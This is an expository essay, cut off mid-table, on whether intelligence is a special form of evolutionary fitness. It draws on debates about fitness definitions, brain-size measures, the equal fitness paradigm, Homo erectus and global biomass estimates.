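# Is intelligence a special kind of evolutionary fitness or one adaptation among many?

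## The question and the terms it uses

Biologists and philosophers disagree about how special intelligence is among the traits that evolution has produced. Most living things have little or none. Bacteria, plants and oysters persist in great numbers without much of it, while humans, with their large brains, have altered the whole planet. Some see intelligence as an adaptation like thick fur or a hard shell, useful in some places and a waste of energy in others. Others hold that human thinking changes the course of evolution as no other trait does.

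Eugene Robin, a physiologist at Stanford University, argued for the ordinary-trait view in a 1973 paper, "The Evolutionary Advantages of Being Stupid". He objected to equating high intelligence with evolutionary superiority, which ranks humans first by choosing the one scale on which they lead. According to Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026), he borrowed a question from the science-fiction author Isaac Asimov: "Which is the fitter, a man or an oyster?" Robin answered that it depends on conditions. If a flood covered the Earth, the oyster would be fitter. Under some conditions, he wrote, "It might be more useful to be 'stupid' rather than 'intelligent.'" Conditions also change over time, so a trait that helps a species in one age can handicap it in another. Robin's example was the dinosaurs. Their great size made them good hunters, but it also meant they needed more food than a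 changed world might supply, as Life Lines' *Is there an evolutionary advantage to being ‘stupid’?* (2017) summarises the point.

The flood example is designed to favor the oyster, and draining the seas would reverse the result. The thought experiment therefore shows that nobody can rank the fitness of two organisms without specifying an environment. It doesn't settle the harder question of whether intelligence helps in most environments or only a few.

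### Natural selection, adaptation, trade-off and niche

Natural selection happens when individuals differ, when some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and when the offspring inherit those differences. For example, a few cells in a colony of bacteria may carry a mutation that lets them survive an antibiotic. The drug kills the rest, the survivors divide, and soon nearly every cell in the colony carries the mutation, although no single cell has learned anything.

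An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. In *Adaptation*, the biologist Lewontin (1978) described the usual view that the outside world sets "problems" and organisms evolve "solutions". His example was the forelimb of the reptiles from which birds descend, whose bone, muscle and skin changed step by step until it became a wing.

Adaptations involve trade-offs, in which a gain in one respect brings a loss in another. Brain tissue is a standard example because it uses so much energy. According to a letter in the journal Inference (2021), muscle needs less than 5% of the energy that the same amount of brain tissue needs. The brains of certain shrews, moles and stoats shrink by up to a quarter each autumn and grow back in spring. This helps the animals survive the winter on less food, but they perform worse on cognitive tests while their brains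 are smaller.

The balance depends on the niche, meaning the conditions and resources a species uses to survive. The koala's niche is eating eucalyptus leaves, which are toxic and poor in nutrients. Koalas sleep for up to 22 hours a day, seldom come to the ground, and have smaller and smoother brains than kangaroos and wallabies. Asimov's oyster is a more extreme case. According to Nautilus, the snail-like ancestors of clams and oysters grazed on the sea bottom and had heads, which their descendants lost.

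Fitness is how well an organism, or a type of organism, is disposed to survive and reproduce in a given environment. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret that disposition, but this definition is enough to understand Asimov's question.

### Intelligence and general cognition

Researchers do not agree on a definition of intelligence. *NSF Workshop Report* (Gogola, Joyce and colleagues, 2025), which records a meeting of neuroscientists who study animals from flies to macaques, draws on Legg and Hutter's collection of at least 71 definitions. It adopts the definition with which Legg and Hutter tried to condense them: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This wording is a problem for the present question because, if survival and reproduction count among an animal's goals, intelligence promotes fitness in many environments by definition,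 and no observation could show otherwise.

A narrower definition, which leaves the question open, is that intelligence is the capacity to learn, solve problems and adjust behaviour to new circumstances within a lifetime. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) draw a similar account of animal intelligence from earlier work, in which an animal gains knowledge by interacting with its surroundings, uses it in familiar and novel settings, and takes on problems it has not met before.

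Complicated behaviour alone does not qualify as intelligence. A digging wasp measures a hole before placing a larva and a prey item in it, which looks like forethought, but it has to restart the whole sequence if anything interrupts it. Flexible behaviour does not prove that an animal reasons or plans. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, point out that simpler mechanisms can often explain it, but reject a blanket preference for the simpler explanation. The definition above therefore concerns what an animal can do, regardless of the mental processes behind it.

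General cognition is intelligence that works on many kinds of problem, including ones the species never met before. Its opposite is a specialised ability, such as an outstanding memory for where food is hidden in an animal with no other unusual talent. Burkart and her co-authors explain why we might expect evolution to produce specialised abilities and little else. When the same problem recurs over many generations, an inherited solution is quick and reliable. A general learner has to work the solution out slowly, may get it wrong, and may need a disproportionate amount of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. By this reasoning, general cognition should evolve where physical or social conditions are hard to predict, and its existence anywhere is something of a puzzle.

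In humans the evidence for general intelligence comes largely from test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for about 40% of the variation. Studies of rodents and primates have found similar patterns, though Burkart and colleagues think that researchers, especially those who work on primates, still have to show that the animal factor is the same thing as general intelligence. *g* describes differences among members of one species and does not rank species against each other. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, regard any such ranking as a relic of the old ladder of nature, with humans at the top. They note that researchers have called crows "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether apes are wingless crows. In their view an animal's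 senses and way of moving are part of its cognition, so it makes little sense to subtract them to find a pure quantity of intelligence. That is a good reason to compare species on particular abilities and to distrust overall rankings.

### Brain size as a stand-in

Much of the evidence on intelligence and evolution is about brains, because researchers can weigh a brain or measure the inside of a fossil skull. Testing hundreds of species on the same problems is slow, and testing extinct ones is impossible.

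Among closely related species, brain size works fairly well as a substitute for intelligence. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports that in passerines, the order that includes sparrows and crows, species with larger brains solved more problems in captivity, whether or not brain size was corrected for body size. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* lists a similar result for 39 species of carnivore, but still calls the general hypothesis "highly controversial".

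Brain size is not a dependable guide to intelligence across distantly related groups. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, tested the ability to hold back an unhelpful movement. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, observes that birds with larger brains scored better, yet the birds did as well as primates with far bigger brains. Bees can solve novel problems and learn from one another with brains about a millionth the size of a large mammal's. Two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are outside its brain. Brain size does not reliably predict energy use either. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* reports that workers of one species had brains twice as heavy as those of another, but their brains used slightly less energy (1.64 against 1.76 microwatts).

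Bodies add a further complication, since large animals have large brains whatever they do with them. A common correction is the encephalisation quotient, or EQ, which divides an animal's brain weight by the brain weight typical of a mammal of its size. In Jerison's version, with weights in grams,

EQ = brain weight / (0.12 × body weight^0.67).

Humans have an encephalization quotient (EQ) of about 7. A sperm whale's brain weighs 8 kilograms, several times as much as a human's, but the EQ formula gives nearly 14 kilograms as typical for an animal of 36 tonnes, so the whale's EQ is only 0.58.

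Robin's own evidence had this problem. He held that diving mammals do better with small brains, because a brain needs oxygen and a submerged animal cannot breathe. In the three species he used as support, the bottlenose dolphin, the harbour seal and the Weddell seal, longer dives went with smaller brains relative to body size. Marino, Sol and colleagues (2006), in *Does Diving Limit Brain Size in Cetaceans?*, repeated the test on 23 species of whale and dolphin with six measures of relative brain size. Five of the six gave Robin's result. But when the researchers added body size to the analysis as a separate factor, only body size predicted how long an animal could stay down.

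Body size explains why species with smaller brains relative to their bodies dive longer. Brain size increases more slowly than body size from one species to the next, so big animals have a low ratio of brain to body. They also dive longer because their muscles store more oxygen and use it up more slowly. The brain of a tucuxi, a small dolphin, makes up 1.6% of its weight, and its longest recorded dive is a minute and a half. For the sperm whale, the figures are 0.02% and 73 minutes. Without accounting for body size, these figures would suggest that brains hinder diving.

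This refutes Robin's best-known example as it applies to whales and dolphins. It does not affect his work on turtles, which can stay underwater for more than a week because their brains switch to producing energy without oxygen and become less active. It also leaves his general point about changing conditions intact, since that point does not depend on diving.

More recent work suggests that the usual corrections for body size are faulty. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) shows that the relation between brain and body size across mammals is a curve on logarithmic scales, where researchers had routinely fitted a straight line. A straight line makes the largest species look smaller-brained than they are, and Venditti and colleagues conclude that earlier findings about relative brain size need to be re-examined. Relative brain size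 can also rise without the brain growing. A study of 1,400 living and extinct mammals, described in the Natural History Museum's *Evolving a bigger brain isn't always about intelligence*, found that many lineages that seemed to have evolved bigger brains had in fact evolved smaller bodies.

### What "a kind of fitness" could mean

Intelligence cannot literally be a kind of fitness. Intelligence is a trait, like sharp teeth, while fitness is a measure of how well an organism's traits work in its environment. Philosophers of biology often write the comparison as "x is fitter than y in E", where E is the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* traces this form to work of the late 1970s. An animal that moves from a forest to a desert keeps its intelligence, but its fitness may fall sharply. And if intelligence and fitness were the same thing, nobody would need to investigate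 whether clever animals leave more offspring.

People who talk this way usually mean something else, and it could be any of three claims:

1. Intelligence is one contributor to fitness among many.
2. Intelligence contributes to fitness across an unusually wide range of environments.
3. Intelligence does within a lifetime what selection does over generations, and so changes what a lineage can become.

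To test whether intelligence contributes to fitness, researchers measure how well individual animals learn or remember, then track which survive and breed. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 such studies, covering 26 species and 211 comparisons. More than 70% of the comparisons showed no statistically significant link. In most of the rest, better performers survived or bred more successfully. Small studies can easily miss a real effect, and the reviewers did not work out how many had. Still, the results fit a modest contribution that varies with circumstances much better than they fit a large and universal one.

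The claim that intelligence helps in an unusually wide range of environments needs a different sort of evidence. Researchers would have to follow similar animals through many environments, preferably including unfamiliar ones, and see whether the more intelligent kinds keep their advantage. They would also need to compare intelligence with other all-purpose traits, such as breeding fast or waiting out bad years as a seed, to tell whether its range is unusually wide. The claim would fail if the advantage appeared only in a narrow band of conditions, or if fast breeders coped with novelty just as well.

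*The Cosmic Zoo*, a paper on how likely complex life is to evolve, treats learning as an alternative to selection. It defines intelligence as the ability to use experience to anticipate the future "through means other than selection", where selection means the death of those that anticipated wrongly. The bacteria in the antibiotic adapted as a population because the susceptible ones died, whereas a fruit fly that tastes bitter quinine on a pineapple can learn to avoid pineapples and survive.

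But fruit flies have not transformed the biosphere, so the second half of the claim does not follow from the first. If what an animal learns is lost when it dies, the next generation starts from the same point. Counts of surviving offspring cannot show whether intelligence changes what a lineage can become. Showing that it does would require evidence that solutions outlast the individuals who found them, build on one another, and either open up ways of life that the species' bodies would not otherwise allow or change which inherited traits are useful afterwards.

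The modest claim is compatible with both of the bolder ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that thick fur raises the number of surviving offspring by 20% in the Arctic and lowers it everywhere else, while a talent for learning raises it by 2% in each of ten climates, including the Arctic. Fur then matters far more than learning in the Arctic, but only learning increases surviving offspring in all ten climates.

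A trait can have extraordinary effects without an extraordinary origin. Learning ability responds to selection like any other inherited trait. National Geographic's *When It Pays To Be Dumb* describes an experiment in which researchers bred fruit flies from the quickest learners and had markedly better learners within a few dozen generations. Breeding from the slowest learners produced worse ones. Such a trait could still, in some lineage, begin to take over part of what selection did before.

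Some of the sceptics' own arguments rely on this possibility. Gregg (2022), in *What's so great about human intelligence?*, observes that most animals get by without understanding causes, and adds that causal reasoning has given humans weapons of mass destruction and a climate emergency. Robin made a similar complaint about the brain that composed the *Eroica* symphony and also built the hydrogen bomb. These are reasons to doubt that intelligence will keep serving human fitness, but poor reasons to think it an ordinary trait, since the worry is that it has given one species the power to change the conditions of life on Earth.

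## What fitness measures and why it does not rank species

### Circularity and propensities

Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and critics have long complained that it is empty. If the fittest organisms are defined as the ones that survive and breed, fitness cannot explain why they did so. Suppose the clever crows in a wood raise more chicks than the others, and a biologist says this is because they are fitter. On that definition, the biologist has only repeated that they raised more chicks. Some biologists have invited this objection by describing fitness in such terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes C.H. Waddington, who in 1968 described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

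Counting offspring also fails to account for luck. If a falling branch kills one of two identical crows before it breeds, the other will leave more chicks even though it was no better suited to their environment.

Robert Brandon, in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty, in 1979, proposed that fitness is a propensity, a disposition that shows itself with some probability. A crow can be fit and still die without chicks, just as a thin glass can be fragile and never break. Fitness then explains reproduction much as fragility explains breakage. On this view, the statement that fitter organisms leave more offspring is about what will probably happen, and it can fail in a particular case.

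Brandon measured the propensity by the expected number of offspring, which is found by multiplying each possible number by its probability and adding the results. Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, gives the example of an organism with a 50% chance of no offspring, a 25% chance of one, and a 12.5% chance each of two and three. Its expected number is 0.875, which is roughly the average it would have if it could live its life many times over.

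The expected number of offspring turned out to be too simple a measure of fitness. In an example of Brandon's, one type of organism leaves two offspring in every generation, while another alternates between one and three. Both average two, but growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so after ten generations a single founder of the steady type has 1,024 descendants and a founder of the alternating type has 243.

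Pence and Ramsey's *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (2013) describes two further counterexamples. The first is a "grandchildless" mutation in some fruit flies, which has no effect on how many offspring they produce but makes all of those offspring sterile. In the second, two organisms have the same expected number of offspring, but the one that tends to breed earlier is fitter, other things being equal.

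Sober's deeper objection is that fitness is not purely a propensity of the individual organism. A bird whose nests each have a 10% chance of escaping predators might lay ten eggs in one nest or five in each of two. The expected number of surviving offspring is 1 either way, but the variance is 9 with one nest and 4.5 with two. According to a model by the biologist John Gillespie, fitness in such cases is roughly the expected number minus the variance divided by the population size. In a population of 100, that gives 0.91 for one nest and 0.955 for two, a difference of about 5%. In a population of 10,000, the difference is about 0.05%. Each strategy gives the bird the same prospects in both populations, but the strategy's fitness depends on the population size.

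Pence and Ramsey try to save the propensity view with a better formula. They consider every line of descendants an organism might have and follow each one indefinitely. In simplified form,

F = exp( limit, as t grows, of (1/t) × Σ Pr(ω) × ln φ(ω, t) ),

where ω is a possible line of descendants, Pr(ω) is its probability and φ(ω, t) is its size at time t. For Brandon's two types the formula gives 2 and about 1.73, which correctly favours the steady one. The drawback is that an organism whose descendants are certain to die out eventually scores zero, however well they do for the next million years.

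Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends a version that is easier to apply, which ties the propensity to particular environments and populations and to a specified number of generations. Abrams (2009) similarly argues that a comparison of fitness must specify which evolutionary effect it concerns. Naming an environment is therefore not enough to settle Asimov's question about the man and the oyster, because the question also leaves out the population and the period.

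### Fitness as solving design problems

Other philosophers define fitness without counting offspring. On the ecological view, which Bouchard and Rosenberg defended in 2004, one organism is fitter than another if its traits solve the "design problems" of their environment more fully. "Solve" is a metaphor here, so the definition doesn't favour intelligence. An oyster's shell, for example, solves the problem of predators without any thinking.

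The ecological view makes it easier to separate selection from chance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, biologists estimate that two types of organism should leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but the next generation has equal numbers of each. The estimate may have been wrong, or the result may be due to chance, which biologists call drift. Earlier population counts cannot show which explanation is right, because chance may have affected them too. It would help to have evidence about fitness that does not come from counting births, such as one type having better camouflage against the local predators.

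But nobody has a list of design problems or a way to weigh one against another. One crow might find food quickly but be careless about hawks, while another is slow but cautious. The obvious way to tell which does better is to see which leaves more descendants, but then the definition depends on reproduction after all.

Comparing fitness between species is harder still, because they face different problems. Crows have to defend nests, for example, and oysters have to filter seawater. Even a perfect method of scoring each animal on its own problems would not show that one was fitter than the other.

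### How a trait can spread without helping the species

Biologists are usually less interested in the fitness of an individual than in the fitness of a trait. In Sober's example, they are less interested in Charlie the Tuna than in tuna dorsal fins. A trait's fitness is usually defined as the average fitness of the individuals that have it. A clever crow on a poor territory may be less fit than a dull crow on a good one, but cleverness is still the fitter trait if clever crows are fitter on average.

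However, a trait can have a high average fitness without contributing to it. This would be true of cleverness in crows if clever crows happened to hold better territories for some unrelated reason. Some philosophers go further and treat trait fitness as a statistical summary that predicts which traits will spread but does not cause them to. On either view, to show that intelligence itself helps, researchers have to rule out other differences between clever animals and the rest as the cause.

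Suppose that it does help. In an imaginary species that breeds true, a cleverer variant leaves 1.02 surviving offspring for every 1.00 that the others leave, and it starts at 1% of the population. The ratio of clever animals to others begins at 1 to 99 and grows by 2% each generation. To reach 99 to 1 it has to increase 9,801-fold, which takes

ln(9,801) / ln(1.02) ≈ 464 generations.

The clever variant spreads slowly at first, making up about 7% of the population after 100 generations and half after 232. With one generation a year, the whole change takes less than five centuries, which is very fast by evolutionary standards. A 2% advantage is enough to spread the variant through the species, even though it would be hard to detect in a field study.

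Now suppose that the habitat has food for 10,000 animals, and that being clever helps an animal get to the food before its neighbours but does not increase the supply. The number of clever animals rises from 100 to 9,900, while the total population stays at 10,000. At the start, each clever animal leaves an average of 1.0198 surviving offspring, more than the one needed to replace it. By the time clever animals make up 99% of the population, the average has fallen to 1.0002. They still leave 2% more offspring than dull animals, but nearly all their competitors are now clever too.

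So selection can favour a trait without making the species more successful. The habitat would feed more of the clever animals if they could open nuts that no animal had eaten before, but they could also become such good hunters that they wiped out their prey and left the species worse off. We cannot tell which of these happened just from knowing that selection favoured intelligence.

### Growth per generation and growth per year

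Population biologists have two standard measures that can be applied to different species. The net reproductive rate, R0, is the mean number of daughters a female produces over her lifetime. If R0 is above 1 the population grows, and if it is below 1 the population shrinks. The intrinsic rate of increase, r, measures growth per unit of time, and is roughly

r = ln(R0) / G,

where G is the generation time.

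The two measures can give very different results. Glazier (2026), in *Are All Species Created Equal?*, compares a deer with a deer mouse. They may have a similar R0, but deer mice mature younger and have more generations in the same period, so their numbers can grow much faster. The table shows the size of this effect for two imaginary species, each starting with 100 females.

| R0 | Generation time 0.25 years | Generation time 4 years |
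|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | r = 0.38 a year; about 9,700 females after 12 years | r = 0.024 a year; 133 females after 12 years |
| 1.0 | r = 0; 100 females after 12 years | r = 0; 100 females after 12 years |
| 0.9 | r = −0.42 a year; fewer than 1 female after 12 years | r = −0.026 a year; 73 females after 12 years |

When R0 is 1.1, the fast breeder looks far superior. When R0 falls to 0.9, the fast breeder is nearly extinct while the slow breeder has lost about a quarter of its numbers. When numbers are steady, R0 is 1 and r is zero for both.

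No population can grow forever, so over long periods r must average close to zero or below for every species, from bacteria to apes. Measured growth rates therefore reflect a population's circumstances more than the quality of its members. A rare deer species that has just reached an empty island may have a higher r than mice in a crowded field. Glazier cites the biologist Derek Roff's advice to use r for growing or unstable populations and R0 for stationary ones. That advice is sensible for studying how populations change, but neither number is a basis for ranking species.

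Biologists can instead compare how fast species' populations grow under ideal conditions. Small, short-lived organisms have by far the highest rates. Primate populations grow slowly even for the animals' size, because primates live longer and reproduce more slowly than most mammals of the same weight. If maximum growth rate measured fitness, primates would be among the less fit animals, despite being one of the brainiest groups.

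### The equal fitness paradigm

In 2018, the ecologists James Brown, Charles Hall and Richard Sibly argued that all species are about equally fit, an idea they called the "equal fitness paradigm". They wanted to explain how microbes that live for hours and trees that live for centuries can both persist. "There is no single way of living and using energy that is best," they said in an announcement from the University of Reading. Any species that gains an advantage will soon lose it as its competitors adapt.

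They measure fitness by the energy that parents pass on to surviving offspring. The equation, as *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* presents it, is

E = P × G × F × Q.

P is the mass of new tissue, in growth and offspring, that each gram of body produces per year, and G is the generation time in years. F is the fraction of the new tissue that ends up in surviving offspring, and Q is the energy in a gram of dry tissue, about 22.4 kilojoules.

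The argument depends on annual production per gram of body (P) falling and generation time (G) rising as bodies get bigger. On the 2018 estimates, a typical organism with a dry weight of 1 gram produces 2.54 grams of tissue per gram of body each year and has a generation time of 3 years. A 10-kilogram organism produces a tenth as much per gram each year, but its generation time is ten times as long, so both produce 7.62 grams per gram of body in a generation. If 13% of this survives, each gram of parent leaves about 1 gram of offspring, which contains about 22.4 kilojoules.

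The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Brown, Hall and Sibly calculated the 13% rather than measuring it across species. They assumed that each gram of parent leaves 22.4 kilojoules of surviving offspring and solved for F. Their two separate estimates were 50% for a microbe that reproduces by dividing and about 15% for a sockeye salmon. These differ more than threefold, though that range is small compared with the differences in body size.

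The equality also has a simpler explanation. In a steady population, each parent leaves on average one offspring that grows up to replace it, so a gram of parent must leave about a gram of offspring, however the organism uses its energy. Supporters of the paradigm are aware of this problem. A 2021 review, *Universal rules of life*, concedes that the paradigm "may seem tautological" but holds that it still reflects general laws about how living things use energy. Burger (2024), in *Metabolic scaling, life history, and the equal fitness paradigm*, finds mixed support for the predicted relation between body size and the pace of life, and says that the paradigm does not depend on any particular relation. This protects the paradigm from conflicting data, but leaves little in it beyond the fact that R0 is 1 in a steady population.

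A trade-off between fast breeding and long life does not guarantee equal lifetime fitness either. A species that has 10 young a year for 2 years produces 20 in a lifetime. One that has 5 a year for 4 years also produces 20, but one that has 5 a year for 3 years produces only 15, even though it also breeds more slowly and lives longer than the first. *Different but equal*, a 2010 paper on ecological models that treat species as interchangeable, shows mathematically that species have equal lifetime fitness only if they trade survival against reproduction at exactly the right rate.

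### Glazier's critique

Glazier tested the paradigm on birds and mammals, mostly with data that its supporters had collected. He plotted lifetime production of surviving offspring, per gram of parent, against body mass on logarithmic scales. If all species were equally fit on this measure, the line would be flat. It sloped downwards in both groups. The slope was steeper when he divided lifetime production by the age at which females mature, which gives a measure resembling r.

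| Measure | Slope in birds | Slope in mammals | Change when body mass rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime production (resembles R0) | −0.131 (361 species) | −0.092 (209 species) | 26% lower in birds, 19% lower in mammals |
| Lifetime production divided by age at maturity (resembles r) | −0.308 (276 species) | −0.314 (195 species) | About half in both |

The scatter around the lines matters at least as much as the slopes. Species of similar size differed about a hundredfold in lifetime production, and body mass accounted for only about 9% of the variation in birds and 16% in mammals. Differences that large on the paradigm's own measure make it hard to call the species equally fit. Some of the spread is probably measurement error, but Glazier does not say how much.

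The slopes for lifetime production are less reliable. Glazier complains that the supporters' data give many small birds and mammals generation times of more than ten years, often longer than they can expect to live in the wild. Such errors would exaggerate the lifetime production of small species and could create part of the downward slope. He also did not correct for shared ancestry, although closely related species tend to be alike and so are not fully independent evidence. He thinks a correction would change the exact slopes but probably not their direction, which seems a safe assumption for the steeper pair but less so for the shallow ones.

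Glazier also argues that equal fitness would make selection between species impossible. His argument holds only if the paradigm's measure covers everything that matters to a species' survival, and he says it does not. Two species can have the same lifetime production per gram while one is widespread and the other is confined to a single valley, where a severe fire could wipe it out.

Neither side supports the idea that intelligent species are fitter. If the equal fitness paradigm is right, a chimpanzee and an alga have about the same fitness, because steady populations replace themselves whether or not intelligence is useful. If Glazier is right, species do differ in fitness, but he identifies fitness with reproductive power, which is highest in the smallest organisms. He did not include brain size or intelligence in his regressions, so they cannot show what either contributes. He credits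 large animals with a different strength, which he calls adaptiveness, in that they survive better and acquire resources more efficiently. Intelligence might well add to adaptiveness, but showing this would require evidence about how species persist, spread and compete, which reproductive rates do not provide.

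## What counts as a successful species, and how brainless organisms compare

Reproductive rates cannot rank species, so people who call one species more successful than another have to measure something else. They have used at least seven measures:

- persistence, or how long the species or its lineage has lasted
- range, or how much of the planet and how many kinds of habitat it occupies
- numbers, meaning living individuals
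- biomass, the combined weight of those individuals, usually given as weight of carbon because bodies differ in how much water they hold
- energy use, from food and, in our case, fuel
- descendant species, or how many species it has given rise to
- control of the environment, or how far it changes conditions for itself and others

The choice of measure often determines which organisms count as most successful. Viruses would rank first by number, though many biologists do not regard them as alive. There are at least ten viruses for every bacterium, according to the biologist Slijepcevic in *The Astrobiological Cat* (2019).

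### Success and standards of value

Desmond and Ramsey (2023), in the *Introduction* to the essay collection *Human Success*, argue that "success" is partly a value term. It can be shorthand for a measure such as range or population size, and in that sense different species succeed in different ways. But people who seek success usually want power or status, and those who call humans successful may be bringing that idea into biology. In 1990, the entomologist E. O. Wilson similarly called "success" and "dominance" "risky words to use in biology", but he thought biologists needed them because some kinds of organism really are dominant. Desmond and Ramsey agree on both points.

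McShea (2023) argues in *Evolutionary Success* that calling a species successful always relies on some standard of value, stated or not. He imagines a species that spreads by using up its surroundings and destroying its competitors. It does well by numbers, but many people would be uneasy calling it a success, and he thinks this is because of their own values.

McShea considers six possible sources for a standard: God, nature, reason, culture, the individual and human nature. He rejects most of them. We have no reliable way to learn what God prefers, facts about nature do not entail that anything is good, and cultures and individuals disagree. That leaves human nature, meaning what people almost everywhere approve of, and nature in a metaphorical sense, meaning whatever evolution tends to promote, regardless of human approval. Most of the seven measures above rely on this metaphorical sense.

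In McShea's view, there is no objective way to choose between these two standards, and success by one is no evidence of success by the other. He objects to people switching standards partway through an argument. For example, someone might say that humans are successful because their population has grown, and then count effective population control as a further success. Evolution promotes population growth, but population control appeals to people because of what they want for themselves.

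Both sides of the debate about intelligence can make the mistake of switching standards of success partway through an argument. An admirer of the human brain might start with population size, find that ants far outnumber humans, and switch to technology. A sceptic might start with how long bacteria have lasted and end with how badly humans treat the planet, which is a moral complaint. Intelligence is also on McShea's list of traits that supposedly increase over the history of life, but choosing it as the standard of success makes humans the winners by definition, as Robin objected in 1973.

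McShea also doubts that anyone will find a way to combine the measures into a single score, because nobody knows how to weight them. A species can do very well on one measure and badly on another, and there may be no fact about how successful it is overall.

### The case of *Homo erectus*

*Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of ours, shows how much the choice of measure matters. It made stone tools, and its brain was larger than a chimpanzee's but smaller on average than ours. A skull fragment from Drimolen cave in South Africa is about 2 million years old, according to Ancient Herald's *Adult Homo erectus fossil from Drimolen dated to 2 million years* (2026). The last known members lived at Ngandong in Java, where Rizal, Westaway and Zaim, in *Last appearance of Homo erectus at Ngandong, Java* (2019), dated the bone bed to between 117,000 and 108,000 years ago. The species therefore lasted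 about 1.9 million years, more than six times as long as *Homo sapiens* has so far, since we appeared about 300,000 years ago (*Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*).

Recent finds suggest that *Homo erectus* was also more adaptable than researchers thought. Ancient Herald's *Homo erectus teeth from southern China rainforest caves dated* (2026) describes eight teeth between 324,000 and 184,000 years old. Previously, the youngest securely dated *Homo erectus* fossils from mainland Asia were about 400,000 years old. The teeth came from individuals who lived in dense tropical rainforest. Kuta (2026) reports in *Teeth Discovered in Two Chinese Caves Are Rewriting the Story* that this undermines a common theory about why the species died out.

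The figure of 1.9 million years depends on which fossils belong to *H. erectus*. In *Homo erectus survived longer in Asia than previously estimated* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean news report, an anthropologist says that researchers have given Asian fossils from this period several names, a confusion known as the "muddle in the middle". If some of the fossils now called *H. erectus* belong to other species, *H. erectus* could have survived for less time.

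The comparison also uses the full lifespan of *H. erectus* but only the lifespan so far of *H. sapiens*, so it is fairer to compare the two species at the same age. *H. erectus* may have reached Java by about 1.8 million years ago, the date proposed in *Javanese Homo erectus on the move in SE Asia circa 1.8 Ma*, although *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader’s Cave)* places it in the region only after 1.5 million years ago. If the earlier date is right, *H. erectus* had spread from southern Africa to Indonesia by the time it was as old as we are now. *H. sapiens* now lives on every continent and numbers 8 billion. Nobody knows how many *H. erectus* there were, but they lived at much lower densities than we do and had longer gaps between births.

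Even in the time of *H. erectus*, the more numerous species could be the one that died out first. At Drimolen, judging by the fossils, its large-toothed relative *Paranthropus robustus* outnumbered it ten to one. Yet *P. robustus* died out roughly a million years ago, long before *H. erectus* did. *H. erectus* may also have left more descendant species than we have. The small-bodied humans of Flores and Luzon, *H. floresiensis* and *H. luzonensis*, are probably related to it and may descend from it, whereas *H. sapiens* has produced no new species.

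None of this shows that intelligence shortens a species' life. *H. erectus* had a smaller brain than ours, but it was still one of the brainiest animals of its time. Its history shows that a large-brained toolmaker can last nearly 2 million years, though *H. erectus* never had weapons that could wipe it out.

### Numbers, weight and energy

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), the standard census of the weight of living things, combines hundreds of studies. For ocean bacteria, for instance, it multiplies the average number of cells in a given volume of water at each depth by the amount of water and the carbon in a typical cell. It estimates that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants account for 450 billion tonnes, bacteria for 70 billion and all animals for about 2 billion. Humans account for 0.06 billion, or about 0.01% of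 the total.

Bar-On and his co-authors say the figure for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, mainly because most bacteria live deep underground, where sampling is difficult. In *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface*, Magnabosco and colleagues (2018) used new underground counts and estimated only 23 to 31 gigatonnes for bacteria and archaea together. (Archaea are single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate domain of life.) Even 23 gigatonnes is nearly 400 times the human figure.

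*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss and colleagues, 2022) estimates that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person. It drew on 489 studies, using samples of leaf litter to estimate how many ants live on a square metre of ground in each type of habitat, then scaling up to the whole planet. This gave 3 quadrillion ants foraging on the ground. Most of the total comes from adding ants in trees and ants that stay in their nests, and there is less evidence for these additions than for the ground counts.

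The census puts the world's ants at 12 million tonnes of carbon, or about a fifth of human weight, though people often say that ants and humans weigh the same. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) independently puts the dry weight of insects, mites and similar animals in the soil at about 200 million tonnes and attributes a tenth of it, about 20 million tonnes, to ants. This is close to the 24 million tonnes or so that the census implies, since roughly half of dry weight is carbon.

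Energy use is harder to compare. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, estimate that human transport uses about 4,000 gigawatts, a third of the energy humanity consumes, which implies a total of about 12,000. All wild land mammals together use about 2 gigawatts to move. Fish use about as much energy to swim as humans use in all their vehicles. Christopher Field and colleagues estimated in 1998 that land plants store about 56 gigatonnes of carbon each year, after subtracting what they use themselves. At about 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon, this is equivalent to 70,000 gigawatts.

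The table compares humans with three large groups and with horseshoe crabs. Horseshoe crabs are armoured sea animals with small, simple brains, and their outward form has changed little over hundreds of millions of years.

| Measure | Humans | Bacteria | Land plants | Ants | Horseshoe crabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence so far (millions of years) | 0.3 | At least 3,500 | About 470 | At least 100 | About 445 |
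| Range | Every continent | Land, sea and deep rock | Every continent | All land except polar regions | Some coasts of Asia and North America |
| Numbers | 8 billion | About 10^30 | 3 trillion trees, plus smaller plants | 20 quadrillion | No global count |
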